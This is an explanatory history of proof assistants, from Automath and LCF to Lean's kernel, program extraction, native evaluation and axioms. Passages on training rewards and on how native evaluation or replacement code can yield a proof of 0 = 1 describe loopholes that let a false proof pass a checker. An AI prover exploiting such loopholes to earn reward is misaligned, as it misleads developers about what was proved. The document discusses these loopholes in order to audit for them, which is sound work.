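One Automath project already worked this way. As a student exercise, Wieringa wrote a program that took three numbers p, q and r with p × q = r and wrote out an Automath proof of the equation, which the ordinary checker then checked. Nobody had to trust Wieringa's program, because a mistake in it would have produced a proof that the checker rejected.

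### Martin-Löf's type theory and Girard's paradox

All of this assumes that the rules of the logic are sound. In 1971 Martin-Löf proposed a type theory as a foundation for constructive mathematics. It had a type of all types, which was therefore a member of itself. A year later Girard showed that this makes every statement provable in the theory.

Girard's argument adapts an old paradox about orderings. A well-ordering is an ordered collection in which nobody can keep going down forever. The natural numbers are an example, since anyone who starts at 1,000 and goes down must stop after at most 1,000 steps. One well-ordering is shorter than another if it matches an initial part of it. In outline, the paradox goes like this:

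1. With a type of all types, one can form the collection W of all well-orderings.
2. Ordered by length, W is itself a well-ordering, and every member of W is shorter than W.
3. Since W contains all well-orderings, it contains W. So W is shorter than W.
4. One can then go down forever, from W to W to W, which is impossible in a well-ordering.

Written as a program, this argument has the type ⊥. No program of that type can finish, so Girard's program runs forever, and every statement can be proved in the theory that allows it. A checker for this theory could apply every rule correctly and still accept a proof that 0 = 1. It might also never finish, since it evaluates expressions to compare types.

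Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a series of universes. The first universe contains ordinary types such as Nat, the second contains the first, and so on. No universe contains itself. Lean and Rocq have a similar series. Martin-Löf's theory also had the natural numbers and recursion built in, so `zero_add` is a program that runs.

### The calculus of constructions

In a paper of 1988, the French computer scientists Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet combined two earlier ideas. From Automath they took types that mention values, and from Girard's work functions that take types as inputs. They called the result the calculus of constructions. It needs so few rules because users can define the logical connectives. Two examples, with Prop for the type of all propositions:

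```
falsehood    (X : Prop) → X
A or B       (X : Prop) → ((A → X) → ((B → X) → X))
```

A proof of falsehood would be a function that takes any proposition X and returns a proof of X. A proof of "A or B" is a function that takes any proposition X, a method for proving X from A, and a method for proving X from B, and returns a proof of X. For example, if a is a proof of A, then the function that applies the first method to a is a proof of "A or B".

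In these definitions, "all propositions" includes the proposition being defined, which is slightly worrying after Girard's paradox. But Prop is not itself a proposition, and Coquand proved that every evaluation in the calculus ends.

Numbers were less satisfactory. It is possible to define them as functions too, but then induction does not follow from the definition and has to be an axiom again, as in Automath. Coquand and Christine Paulin solved this by adding inductive types, in a paper for a 1988 conference. To define an inductive type, the user lists the ways to build its members. For Nat there are two, 0 and S. The system then supplies a rule for recursion:

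```
rec : P(0) → (((m : Nat) → (P(m) → P(S(m)))) → ((n : Nat) → P(n)))

rec b s 0      becomes   b
rec b s S(m)   becomes   s m (rec b s m)
```

The first line is the principle of induction, which gives a proof of P(n) for all n from a base case b and a step s. The other two lines describe how to run a recursive program. If P(n) is the statement 0 + n = n, the rule gives `zero_add`. If P(n) is the type Nat for every n, the same rule defines ordinary functions on numbers, such as doubling. The calculus of constructions became the basis of Coq, now called Rocq, and Lean's logic belongs to the same family.

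### Milner's design: theorems without stored proofs

Milner found a different way to make a proof checker reliable. His first system, Stanford LCF of 1972, stored its proofs and kept running out of memory. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, the computer, which dozens of researchers shared, could address little more than one megabyte. Milner designed the next version, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out each step of a proof but keep only the resulting theorem. The computer scientist Michael Gordon, whom Paulson quotes, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

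If the proof is gone, something else has to guarantee that there was one. Milner's group designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can define a protected type, whose values only certain functions can create. In LCF the protected type is `thm`, for "theorem", and the only functions that create its values are the axioms and rules of inference. For example:

```
modus_ponens : thm → (thm → thm)
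```

This function takes two theorems. If the first is "A implies B" and the second is A, it returns the theorem B. Otherwise it reports an error. ML's type checker rejects any program that would make a theorem in some other way. The small protected part of the system is called the kernel, a word people now use for the part of any proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs.

*Extensibility and LCF* explains that users can write any program to look for a proof, as long as the kernel's primitive rules create the theorem. Edinburgh LCF also introduced tactics, commands that reduce a goal to simpler goals. A badly written tactic may crash or run forever, but it can't produce a false theorem.

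This design depends on types, but doesn't use them as Curry and Howard did. In Automath, each proposition is a type of its own, and type checking a proof shows that it proves the proposition. In LCF, all theorems have the same type, `thm`, so type checking an ML program does not show what it proves, or whether it proves anything. To find out, one has to run the program and see which theorem it returns. Running the program carries out the inferences one after another, whereas evaluating a proof term simplifies the proof. Paulson says that Milner's protected types have "absolutely nothing to do with" propositions as types.

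HOL, HOL Light and Isabelle all descend from Edinburgh LCF. The table compares their design with that of systems that store proof terms.

| | Stored proof terms (Automath, Rocq) | LCF design (HOL, Isabelle) |
|---|---|---|
| What one has to trust | the logic and one checker, which can be one's own | the logic, the kernel, and the ML system that protects `thm` |
| What the system keeps | the complete proof | the theorem |
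| What one can recheck | the stored proof, with an independent program | the user's script, by running it again in the same system |

Peano Lab's text points out that one wrong inference rule ruins an LCF kernel, and one error in the checker ruins a system with proof terms. But a separate final check can catch errors in the rest of the program. In 2026 an audit of Lambda Lab, a related teaching program, found that four defects together made it announce a proof of a statement that cannot be proved in its logic. The program had relied on its tactics to report when a proof was complete, so its developers added a final check of the finished proof.

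Paulson argued against proof terms again in 2026. He thinks people attach too much importance to storing them, and notes that Coq users have many tricks for keeping their stored proofs small. He uses his own computer's 32 gigabytes of memory to run six automatic provers at once. He prefers proofs that people can read, partly because a readable proof can expose a wrong definition, which neither design detects. The two approaches also differ less than the table suggests, since an LCF kernel can record each inference as it makes it, and some later systems offer this as an option.

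A system can also store complete proofs without using the correspondence. Metamath keeps every proof in full so that small independent programs can check it, but its proofs are lists of substitutions into earlier theorems, not programs with types. Researchers later trained AI provers on both Metamath and HOL Light.

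## 1980s to 2005: Which proofs can be run, and what they compute

The Automath group checked its proofs but had no reason to run them. In the early 1980s, other researchers began to treat proofs as software. If a proof shows that every input has a suitable output, running the proof on an input should produce such an output.

In *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming* (1982), Martin-Löf presented the type theory he had developed for philosophical reasons as a programming language. In this language, a : A can mean that a is a member of the type A, a proof of the proposition A, or a program that carries out the task A. The third reading comes from Kolmogorov. A formal proof makes explicit the method of computation that constructive mathematicians had left implicit in their proofs. Turning those implicit methods into programs took considerable further work.

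### Splitting a proof into an answer and a certificate

Suppose z proves that every x of type A has some y of type B that stands in the relation R to x. Then z is a function that takes x and returns a pair, and two short programs take the pair apart:

```
z                 : (x : A) → ((y : B) × R(x, y))
λx. first (z x)   : A → B
λx. second (z x)  : (x : A) → R(x, first (z x))
```

The second line is an ordinary program that computes the answer. The third line is a certificate, a proof that the answer is right for every input. Martin-Löf used this construction to prove the axiom of choice, the principle that if every x has a suitable y, some function maps each x to one. Obtaining the program from the proof is called program extraction.

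Robert Constable's group at Cornell University automated extraction in a system called Nuprl. The tutorial by Constable, Allen and colleagues (1985), in *Implementing Mathematics with The Nuprl Proof Development System*, includes a proof that every natural number x has an integer square root, a number y with y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². The proof is by induction. The root of 0 is 0. If r is the root of m, then the root of the next number is either r or r + 1, and a comparison settles which. In the notation of the previous section, the proof contains this program:

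```
root 0     =  0
root S(m)  =  r        if S(m) < (r + 1)²
              r + 1    otherwise
              where r = root m
```

The proof's induction has become a recursion in the program, and its case distinction a test. To find the root of 9, the program first finds the roots of 0 to 8. The result is correct, but the root of a million takes a million steps, because the proof goes up one number at a time.

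Paulin-Mohring (1989), in *Extracting Fω's Programs from Proofs in the Calculus of Constructions*, developed extraction for the logic behind Coq. Fω is a typed lambda calculus, due to Girard, whose types cannot mention values. It has no type such as "proof that p > n", so extraction drops such proofs and keeps the program.

Coq's users decide what extraction keeps from a proof by how they state the theorem. If they write "there exists p" as an ordinary proposition, Coq treats the whole proof only as evidence that the theorem is true, and extraction discards it, including p. To keep p, they have to state the theorem as a type of data with a condition attached.

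### Euclid's theorem as a program

Euclid's theorem says that there are infinitely many primes, or in other words that for every n there is a prime p greater than n. A constructive proof has four steps:

1. Let N = n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n.
2. Let p be the smallest factor of N that is greater than 1.
3. Then p is prime, because any factor of p between 1 and p would be a smaller factor of N.
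4. Also, p is greater than n. Otherwise p would be one of the numbers from 1 to n and would divide n!. Since p also divides N, it would divide the difference N − n!, which is 1. No number greater than 1 does that.

Steps 1 and 2 are the program, and steps 3 and 4 are the certificate. *Euclid's theorem in Agda*, an introduction to another proof assistant based on the correspondence, takes the same route. Running the program on a few inputs gives:

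| n | n! + 1 | Prime factors | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 × 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 121 | 11 × 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 721 | 7 × 103 | 7 |

The answer is always a prime greater than n, but not always the next one. For n = 3, the program skips 5.

The full proof term returns more than the table shows. For n = 5 it returns a pair ⟨11, c⟩, where c proves that 11 is prime and greater than 5. Step 4 derives a contradiction from p ≤ n, so the part of c that proves 11 > 5 is a function of type (11 ≤ 5) → ⊥. Nobody can call this function, because its input would be a proof that 11 ≤ 5, so only its type matters.

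jsCoq's *Infinitude of Primes*, an online demonstration of Coq, uses the first prime divisor of m! + 1 in the same way. The formal statement is `{p | m < p & prime p}`, which is the form that keeps p.

Different proofs of the theorem contain different programs. In *Euclid's theorem*, Wenzel, Wiedijk and Berghofer extracted one from a proof in Isabelle, which descends from LCF but can record its proofs. When they started with 0 and used each answer as the next input, the program returned 2, 3, 7 and 71. It returns the first prime in a list of factors that begins with the larger ones. For 1007, the list is 53, 19. So for n = 6 this program returns 103, while the one above returns 7, and both answers are correct.

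Neither program is a practical way to find primes. For n = 20, N is 2,432,902,008,176,640,001, and its smallest prime factor is 20,639,383. A program that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on needs more than twenty million divisions to find that factor, although 23 would also be a correct answer.

People who want fast programs therefore have to choose their proofs carefully. *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* (Wiesnet, 2025) does this in Minlog, a proof assistant designed for extraction. Users can mark parts of a statement as irrelevant to the computation, and Minlog omits those parts from the program. Wiesnet proves a version of Euclid's theorem in which, for any list of numbers, there is a prime that is not on it. The extracted program finds such a prime in a single line, by multiplying the numbers together, adding 1 and taking the smallest factor greater than 1.

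Wiesnet wrote the algorithm for greatest common divisors first and then proved it correct. An algorithm suited to binary numbers took less than a second on two 10,000-digit numbers, while Euclid's algorithm took more than four minutes on two 5,000-digit ones. A related theorem, Bézout's identity, expresses the greatest common divisor as a difference between multiples of the two numbers. When Wiesnet based its proof on the faster algorithm, the extracted program was worse than the one from a proof based on Euclid's. Its multipliers were correct but far longer than necessary, with more than 4.6 million digits in total for inputs of up to 1,000 digits.

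### An existence proof with no answer in it

Some existence proofs contain no program. A well-known classical example shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. A number is rational if it is a fraction of whole numbers, and irrational otherwise. The square root of 2 is irrational. Let q be √2 raised to the power √2.

- If q is rational, then √2 and √2 are the two numbers we want.
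- If q is irrational, then q and √2 are the two numbers, because q^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

Excluded middle, the classical principle that every statement is either true or false, guarantees that one of the two cases holds. The proof gives two candidate pairs but doesn't determine which is right.

Run as a program, the proof would read the tag on a proof of "q is rational or q is not rational" and return the matching pair. But the proof of that statement comes from the axiom of excluded middle, which has no definition to unfold, so evaluation stops before it reaches a tag. Martin-Löf warned that free use of excluded middle leads to programs "which you did not know how to execute".

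Other proofs of the same theorem do give a specific pair. For example, √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3. The exponent is irrational, because if it were a fraction a/b, then 9^b would equal 2^a, which is impossible since 9^b is odd and 2^a is even. A much harder theorem, proved in 1934 by Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider, implies that q is irrational, so the second pair in the classical proof is the right one.

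A proof can use excluded middle and still yield a program if a calculation can decide which case holds. For whole numbers, Nuprl can prove "x < y or not x < y", and the extracted program compares the two numbers. A proof can also use excluded middle inside a certificate, because extraction discards certificates. Steps 3 and 4 of Euclid's proof could therefore use it without affecting the program.

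### Griffin's programs that change their answers

In the late 1980s, most researchers believed that classical proofs in general had no computational content. Timothy Griffin of Rice University, who had earlier helped to implement Nuprl, came to the question from programming. In his 1988 draft *On a Formal Correspondence Between A-C-Terms and Classical Proofs*, he named a drawback of developing programs from proofs, which was that the resulting languages lacked the control operators of practical languages.

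As a program runs, the computer evaluates one part of an expression while the rest waits for the result. A control operator saves the waiting part as a function. If the program later calls that function with a value, the computer abandons its current work and continues from the saved point with that value. The programming language Scheme has such an operator.

Griffin (1990), in *A Formulae-as-Types Notion of Control*, showed that such an operator can have the type "not not A implies A". This is the classical rule that Automath's users had added as an axiom. The axiom had no way to run, but Griffin's operator does. Excluded middle then also becomes a program, which works like this:

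1. It saves the current point and answers "not A". The proof it supplies is a function that takes a proof of A.
2. If nothing ever calls this function, the answer stands.
3. If something calls the function with a proof of A, the program jumps back to the saved point and answers "A" instead, using the proof it has just received.

Nobody can refute the first answer without supplying exactly what the program needs for the second.

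In the example of the irrational powers, the program would first assume that q is irrational and return q and √2. It would change its answer to √2 and √2 only if it received a proof that q is rational. No such proof exists, so the first answer stands. That answer is correct, but the program reaches it without computing anything about q.

In other cases the first answer is wrong. In classical logic, every function f from natural numbers to natural numbers has a smallest value, so there is an n with f(n) ≤ f(m) for all m. Suppose f(0) = 5, f(1) = 8 and f(2) = 3. A program of Griffin's kind might first answer n = 0. If the rest of the computation tests this against m = 1, the program keeps its answer, because 8 is not smaller than 5. If it tests m = 2, the program jumps back and changes its answer to 2. The answer can change at most five times, because the value of f starts at 5 and gets smaller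 with each change. A user who sees the answer 2 cannot tell whether it is final, because f might have a smaller value at an untested number. No program can find the final answer for every f, since such a program could also be used to determine whether any given program stops.

Griffin translated programs in his typed language into the ordinary typed lambda calculus to prove that their evaluation always ends. A constructive program of type A → B always returns an output of type B, but a classical program of that type may jump elsewhere and never return to its caller, and its type doesn't show whether it will. Griffin left open why classical logic and control operators match.

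Classical proofs are more useful when a calculation can test the answer. For example, a program can check whether a number is a prime greater than n, and revise its answer until one passes. Wiesnet mentions that Ulrich Berger and Helmut Schwichtenberg used Minlog to extract a program for greatest common divisors from a classical proof. *Classical program extraction in the calculus of constructions* later extended extraction from classical proofs to the family of logics that Coq uses.

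### Proof by computation

In the examples so far, someone checks a proof and then runs it. A checker can also run a program while it checks a proof. Coq's checker treats two expressions as the same if they evaluate to the same result, so `refl 4`, a proof that 4 = 4, also proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

This works for much larger calculations too. Suppose a programmer writes a test for prime numbers and proves once that the test is reliable:

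```
test     : Nat → Bool
test_ok  : (n : Nat) → ((test n = true) → Prime n)

test_ok 11 (refl true)  :  Prime 11
```

The last line is a complete proof that 11 is prime. It needs a proof that `test 11 = true`, and it supplies `refl true`, which proves that true = true. The checker evaluates `test 11` to see whether the two statements match. The result is true, so it accepts the proof. For 12 the result would be false, and the checker would reject the proof. In both cases it evaluates `test`, which appears in the statement, but never evaluates the proof `test_ok`.

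The best-known use of this method is Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, which he completed in Coq in 2005. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians took about ten years to notice that it was wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using computer programs to check about a billion cases. They also checked about 10,000 cases by hand, and these hand checks contained several small errors. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in the 1990s, but it still depended on computer programs. Gonthier pointed out in *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008) that running a program again doesn't reveal mistakes in its code.

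The proof begins by supposing that some map needs five colours and taking the smallest such map. It then uses a list of 633 configurations, or arrangements of neighbouring regions, and shows that the smallest map must contain at least one of them but can't contain any. If the map contained one, one could simplify that configuration to get a smaller map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and adjust the colouring until it worked for the original map. Mathematicians call a configuration with this property reducible.

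Reducibility requires most of the computation. Of the 633 configurations, the 137 largest each have a ring of 14 regions around them, which gives about 20 million cases. Gonthier wrote a program in Coq's own language to check reducibility, and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Proving that any one configuration is reducible then takes two steps, applying this result and using `refl`. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* reports that Coq needed an hour to check one of the largest configurations and three days for the whole proof.

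The proof term stays a reasonable size because it does not record the calculation. Anyone checking the stored proof independently must repeat the calculation and trust the software that evaluates it. Gonthier argued that this requires little extra trust, because Coq's language leaves out features that make programs hard to predict, such as rounding, and any practical proof checker has to substitute values into definitions anyway.

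Readers still need to confirm that Gonthier proved the right statement, which means reading about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and about 200 that define the real numbers. Coq has checked the other 60,000 or so lines, so nobody has to review them for correctness. The part of the proof about finite maps uses only constructive logic, but the axioms for the real numbers imply excluded middle. This limits what one could extract from the full theorem, but doesn't affect its value as a proof.

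### Why a certificate is enough for a reward

A proof contains a useful program only if it shows that every input has a suitable output, constructs that output, and does so fast enough to be practical. Many theorems have no output to construct. For example, running `zero_add 2` produces a proof that 0 + 2 = 2, which anyone who has checked `zero_add` already knows.

A training reward for theorem proving needs only a certificate that the theorem is true. Suppose three models have to prove Euclid's theorem that for every n there is a larger prime. The first takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, and the second takes the largest. The third assumes that no prime is greater than n and derives a contradiction. For n = 6, the first proof would compute 7 and the second 103, but no prime can be extracted directly from the third. If the checker accepts classical logic, as Lean does through its classical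 axioms, all three proofs pass and get the same reward. They should, because each one proves the theorem. Running the proofs would add no evidence that the theorem is true, and Lean erases proofs when it compiles programs.

The reward is less informative if the developers want the program itself. The statement then has to include every property they care about, such as that p is the smallest prime greater than n. Speed is usually not part of a type, so correct proofs of the same statement earn the same reward whether their programs are fast or slow. For n = 20, a program that tries 21, 22 and 23 finds a suitable prime almost at once, while the program in Euclid's proof tries more than twenty million divisors.

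## 2013 onwards: How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura began work on Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Like Automath, Lean stores a complete proof term for every theorem, and its logic is a version of the calculus of constructions with inductive types. The current version, Lean 4, is almost entirely rewritten. It was officially released in July 2023 (de Moura, *The State of Lean*, 2026), the same month users finished moving Lean's mathematical library to it.

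That library, Mathlib, held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counts 770 contributors and 28 maintainers, who decide what goes in. More than 50 university courses use Lean, and programmers have installed its editor extension more than 90,000 times since the start of 2024. Companies also use Lean, including Amazon, which uses it to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access a cloud service, according to Lean's website.

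### One theorem, from text to verdict

Suppose a user wants to prove that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. In Lean, this could look as follows:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) : (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)) := by
  intro f
  intro g
  intro a
  apply g
  apply f
  exact a
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces three propositions and states the claim to be proved. The word `by` begins a list of tactics. `intro` assumes the left side of an implication and names that assumption. `apply g` uses `g : B → C` to replace the goal `C` with the goal `B`. `exact a` supplies `a` as a proof of the goal.

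The elaborator runs these tactics in order. Each one fills in part of a proof term, and a question mark stands for the part still missing. Lean's syntax for λx. b is `fun x => b`.

| After the tactic | Still to prove | Proof term so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)) | `?` |
| `intro f` | (B → C) → (A → C) | `fun f => ?` |
| `intro g` | A → C | `fun f g => ?` |
| `intro a` | C | `fun f g a => ?` |
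| `apply g` | B | `fun f g a => g ?` |
| `apply f` | A | `fun f g a => g (f ?)` |
| `exact a` | nothing | `fun f g a => g (f a)` |

The finished term is function composition. It takes functions f and g and an input, then applies f to the input and g to the result. A user who sees this at once can write the term after `:=` without using tactics.

The elaborator then passes the term to the kernel, with the type of each variable written out. The kernel works out the type of the whole term from the types of its parts:

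```
1.  f : A → B,  g : B → C,  a : A
2.  f a : B
3.  g (f a) : C
4.  fun a => g (f a) : A → C
5.  fun g a => g (f a) : (B → C) → (A → C)
6.  fun f g a => g (f a) : (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C))
```

Line 2 is correct because f takes a proof of A and a has type A. Line 3 is correct because g takes a proof of B and, by line 2, f a is a proof of B. Lines 4 to 6 close the three assumptions. The kernel then compares the type in line 6 with the statement of the theorem. They match, so it accepts the proof.

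If the user composes the functions in the wrong order and writes `fun f g a => f (g a)`, Lean reports an error:

```
Application type mismatch: The argument
  a
has type
  A
but is expected to have type
  B
in the application
  g a
```

This message comes from the elaborator, which checks types as it builds the term, so the kernel never receives the faulty proof. If a defective elaborator passed it on, the kernel would reject it for the same reason. In the tactic version, the mistake would be to write `apply f` before `apply g`, and `apply f` would fail because f proves B while the goal is still C.

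### What runs and what does not

When Lean checks this theorem, it runs two programs, the list of tactics and the kernel's type checker. The type checker takes the proof term as input but does not run it as a program.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes a further stage, in which a compiler turns Lean programs into executable files but generates no code for proofs. A user can apply `chain` in later theorems, and the kernel will use its type each time, but normally nobody computes its result for a particular f, g and a.

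As in LCF, nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks every proof they build. According to de Moura, the kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, which makes it much longer than the Automath checker but small compared with the rest of Lean, which is mostly written in Lean itself. The kernel is also fast, taking 34 minutes to check a complete 112-million-line copy of Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a benchmark for checkers.

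The elaborator also keeps the kernel simple by handling recursion. The kernel has no rule that lets a function call itself, only the recursion rules, such as `rec`, that come with each inductive type. When a user writes a recursive function or a proof by induction, the elaborator has to translate it into those rules. A circular proof such as `zero_add n = zero_add n` fails because no translation exists. The compiler receives the original recursive function, since the translated version can be much slower to run. The kernel and the compiler therefore work from different versions of the same function, which matters when a proof relies on compiled code.

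### Prop and proof irrelevance

Lean's lowest universe, Prop, contains the propositions. The universes above it contain types of data, such as numbers and text. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance that does not apply to data.

Function composition shows the difference. Suppose A, B and C are all the type of natural numbers, f doubles a number and g adds 1. Then g (f 3) is 7 and f (g 3) is 8. Both have the right type, but Lean treats them as different numbers. Now suppose A, B and C are all the same proposition. Then g (f a) and f (g a) are both proofs of that proposition, and Lean treats them as equal without inspecting either one.

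This rule would cause a contradiction if programs could freely read what a proof contains. The previous section described two proofs of Euclid's theorem that give the primes 7 and 103 for n = 6. Suppose a function could take a proof that a prime larger than 6 exists and return that prime. It would return 7 for one proof and 103 for the other. But Lean treats the two proofs as equal, and equal inputs give equal outputs, so 7 would equal 103.

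Lean avoids this by restricting how programs can use proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* explains that a program generally can't take a proof apart to obtain data. Some propositions whose proofs involve no choice between alternatives, such as equations, are exceptions. Given a proof that two types are equal, for example, a program can treat a member of one as a member of the other.

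Because programs can't depend on which proof they receive, the compiler can leave proofs out. The *Axioms* chapter of an earlier version of the Lean manual gives the example of `nextOdd`, a function that takes a number k and returns a number together with a proof that it is odd and equals k or k + 1. The kernel checks both parts. The compiled program contains only the instruction to return k if k is odd and k + 1 otherwise, so it returns 5 for both 4 and 5. As in Coq, the user chose to keep the number by declaring the function's result as data with a condition attached.

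### Where evaluation enters the check

In the proof of `chain`, the kernel only compared pairs of types with exactly the same form. Often the two types look different, and the kernel has to compute to check whether they are equal.

```
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

`rfl` is Lean's name for `refl`. The kernel accepts it here, as Coq's checker would, because both sides evaluate to the same number. The kernel could use the rules of addition to rewrite 2 + 2 as S(2 + 1), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. It evaluates only the statement, because the proof, `rfl`, has nothing to evaluate.

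Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean's rules of computation identify them in this way. *The Type System*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists the permitted steps, which include putting an input into a function, replacing a name with its definition, and taking one step of recursion. The statement n + 0 = n also follows by `rfl`, but proving 0 + n = n requires induction, as in `zero_add`.

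Lean can also compute types. The manual defines a function `LengthList` that takes a type and a number and returns the type of lists with exactly that many entries. To check that a list of two strings has the type `LengthList String 2`, Lean must run `LengthList` on `String` and 2. If the user claims the list has five entries, the computed type doesn't match and Lean reports an error.

Lean 4's kernel has 15 built-in functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication and division, because counting up one at a time would be too slow for large numbers. The kernel evaluates the two inputs and applies the computer's own arithmetic. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which presents a second checker for Lean written in Lean, describes this and the other shortcuts that keep the comparison of expressions fast. For example, if two expressions apply the same function, the kernel compares the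 inputs first and replaces the function with its definition only if that comparison fails. If both expressions are proofs of the same proposition, the kernel treats them as equal without comparing them.

The kernel does occasionally evaluate a proof. A function that repeatedly halves a number calls itself on n/2 rather than n − 1, so the basic recursion rule for natural numbers doesn't fit it directly. The elaborator can instead give the kernel a version defined by recursion on a proof that the input keeps getting smaller. To evaluate this version, the kernel may have to evaluate the proof, which is often slow and sometimes gets stuck. The compiled function doesn't contain the proof and runs normally.

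### "decide" and native evaluation

Some statements can be settled by a calculation, and the tactic `decide` does this automatically:

```
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

Lean's library contains decision procedures for many kinds of statement. Given a proposition p, such a procedure returns either `isTrue` with a proof of p or `isFalse` with a proof of "not p". The `decide` tactic finds a suitable procedure and evaluates it, which proves the statement if the result is `isTrue`. If a user tries to prove 1 ≠ 1 with `decide`, it reports that the statement is false. Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem used the same method.

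A user can choose which part of Lean does the calculation. The table follows the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

| Command | What does the calculation | What one has to trust for it |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | the elaborator, and then the kernel again | the kernel |
| `decide +kernel` | the kernel, once | the kernel |
| `decide +native` | compiled code, once | the kernel, the compiler, and any code that replaces a definition |

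Compiled code can be much faster. In the manual, an older form of the third command, `native_decide`, is used to prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean runs the compiled program and adds its answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without a proof and without repeating the calculation.

A mistake in the compiler or a library could therefore produce a proof of a false statement. Lean lets programmers attach a faster replacement to a function, which the compiler uses and the kernel ignores. Suppose someone defines a function that always returns 0 and attaches a replacement that returns 1. The kernel can prove that the function returns 0, and native evaluation can prove that it returns 1. Together these results prove that 0 = 1, from which every other statement follows. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design" and notes that Mathlib avoids it completely.

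According to the manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside an honestly written tactic, because the extra code to be trusted is fixed and its developers have vetted it. Since version 4.29, Lean has also recorded a separate axiom for each calculation that such a tactic hands to compiled code, so a reader can see where a proof depends on one. Developers training an AI system can use this record to reject proofs that depend on compiled code, as part of the axiom audits described in a later section.

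### Three axioms, and what they cost

In Lean, an axiom is a name with a type but no definition. Users can declare any axiom they like, including one whose type is falsehood, from which they can then prove that 2 = 5. Lean keeps track of the axioms behind each theorem, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Most of Lean's mathematics uses only three:

- Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
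- Quotient soundness concerns types in which some members count as the same. One can take the natural numbers, for instance, and identify those that leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The axiom makes 4 and 11 equal in the new type.
- Choice takes a proof that a type has at least one member and produces a member.

Excluded middle is not on the list because it follows from these axioms. A corollary of the second is that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, in its chapter *Axioms and Computation*, then derives "p or not p" for any proposition p by an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem:

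1. Let U be the collection of propositions x for which "x = True, or p" holds, and let V be the collection for which "x = False, or p" holds. Neither is empty, since U contains True and V contains False.
2. Use choice to pick a member u of U and a member v of V.
3. By the definitions of U and V, either p holds, or u is True and v is False. In the second case, u and v are different.
4. If p holds, then U and V both contain every proposition, so U = V. The two uses of choice then have the same input and must give the same result, so u = v.
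5. So either p holds, or u and v are different. If they are different, p can't hold, because by step 4 it would make them equal.

The last step gives "p or not p", but nobody can run this proof to find out which one holds. The result depends on what choice returns, and choice has no definition to evaluate.

The first two axioms interfere with evaluation in a milder way. The tutorial defines one function that returns x and another that returns 0 + x. They agree on every input, so the axioms make them equal. The tutorial then uses this equation to convert the number 0 from type Nat to the same type. The command `#reduce`, which follows the rules of Lean's logic, can't reduce the conversion to 0 because the proof of the equation uses an axiom. But `#eval` prints 0, because it ignores proofs and conversions between types.

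Choice has a greater drawback when a definition uses it to produce data, because the result may not be computable. For any function f that gives different outputs for different inputs, choice provides an inverse, which takes a value b and returns the input that f maps to b, if there is one. No program can do this for every f, because there may be no way to find the input or even to tell whether one exists. Lean requires the user to mark such a definition `noncomputable` and generates no code for it.

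A proof that uses choice needs no such mark. The proof inside `nextOdd` depends on all three axioms, but the function still runs because the compiled program doesn't include the proof. This suits Mathlib, whose stated values include being "classical, not constructive". Mathematicians can use excluded middle freely, and they lose only the ability to run their proofs, which few of them want to do.

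### Carneiro's analysis of the rules

All of this depends on Lean's rules being consistent. For Howard's calculus, consistency followed because every evaluation ends. That argument doesn't work for Lean, because some evaluations never end. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed such an evaluation using Lean's treatment of propositions, and Carneiro shows that their example can also make the kernel's comparison of ordinary numbers run forever.

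Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, proved consistency differently, by interpreting Lean's types as sets. In this kind of interpretation, a true proposition is a set with exactly one member, so all its proofs become the same object, which agrees with proof irrelevance. A false proposition is the empty set, so it can't have a proof, whether or not evaluation ends.

The interpretation needs very large sets to represent Lean's universes. Carneiro assumed ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations of set theory, and ZFC can't prove that they exist. The result is therefore relative, meaning that if Lean's rules proved a falsehood, so would this stronger version of set theory. The proof covers Lean's theory with its three standard axioms, as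 Carneiro explains in a 2025 abstract, also called *Lean4Lean*.

The thesis was about Lean 3. Lean 4 added more general inductive types and a new rule for comparing records, and Carneiro says the proof no longer applies directly, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro also found an error in the thesis's proof of *unique typing*, the theorem that no expression has two essentially different types. The proof of one technical lemma was wrong, so unique typing is now a conjecture. The consistency result still holds because it can be proved without unique typing.

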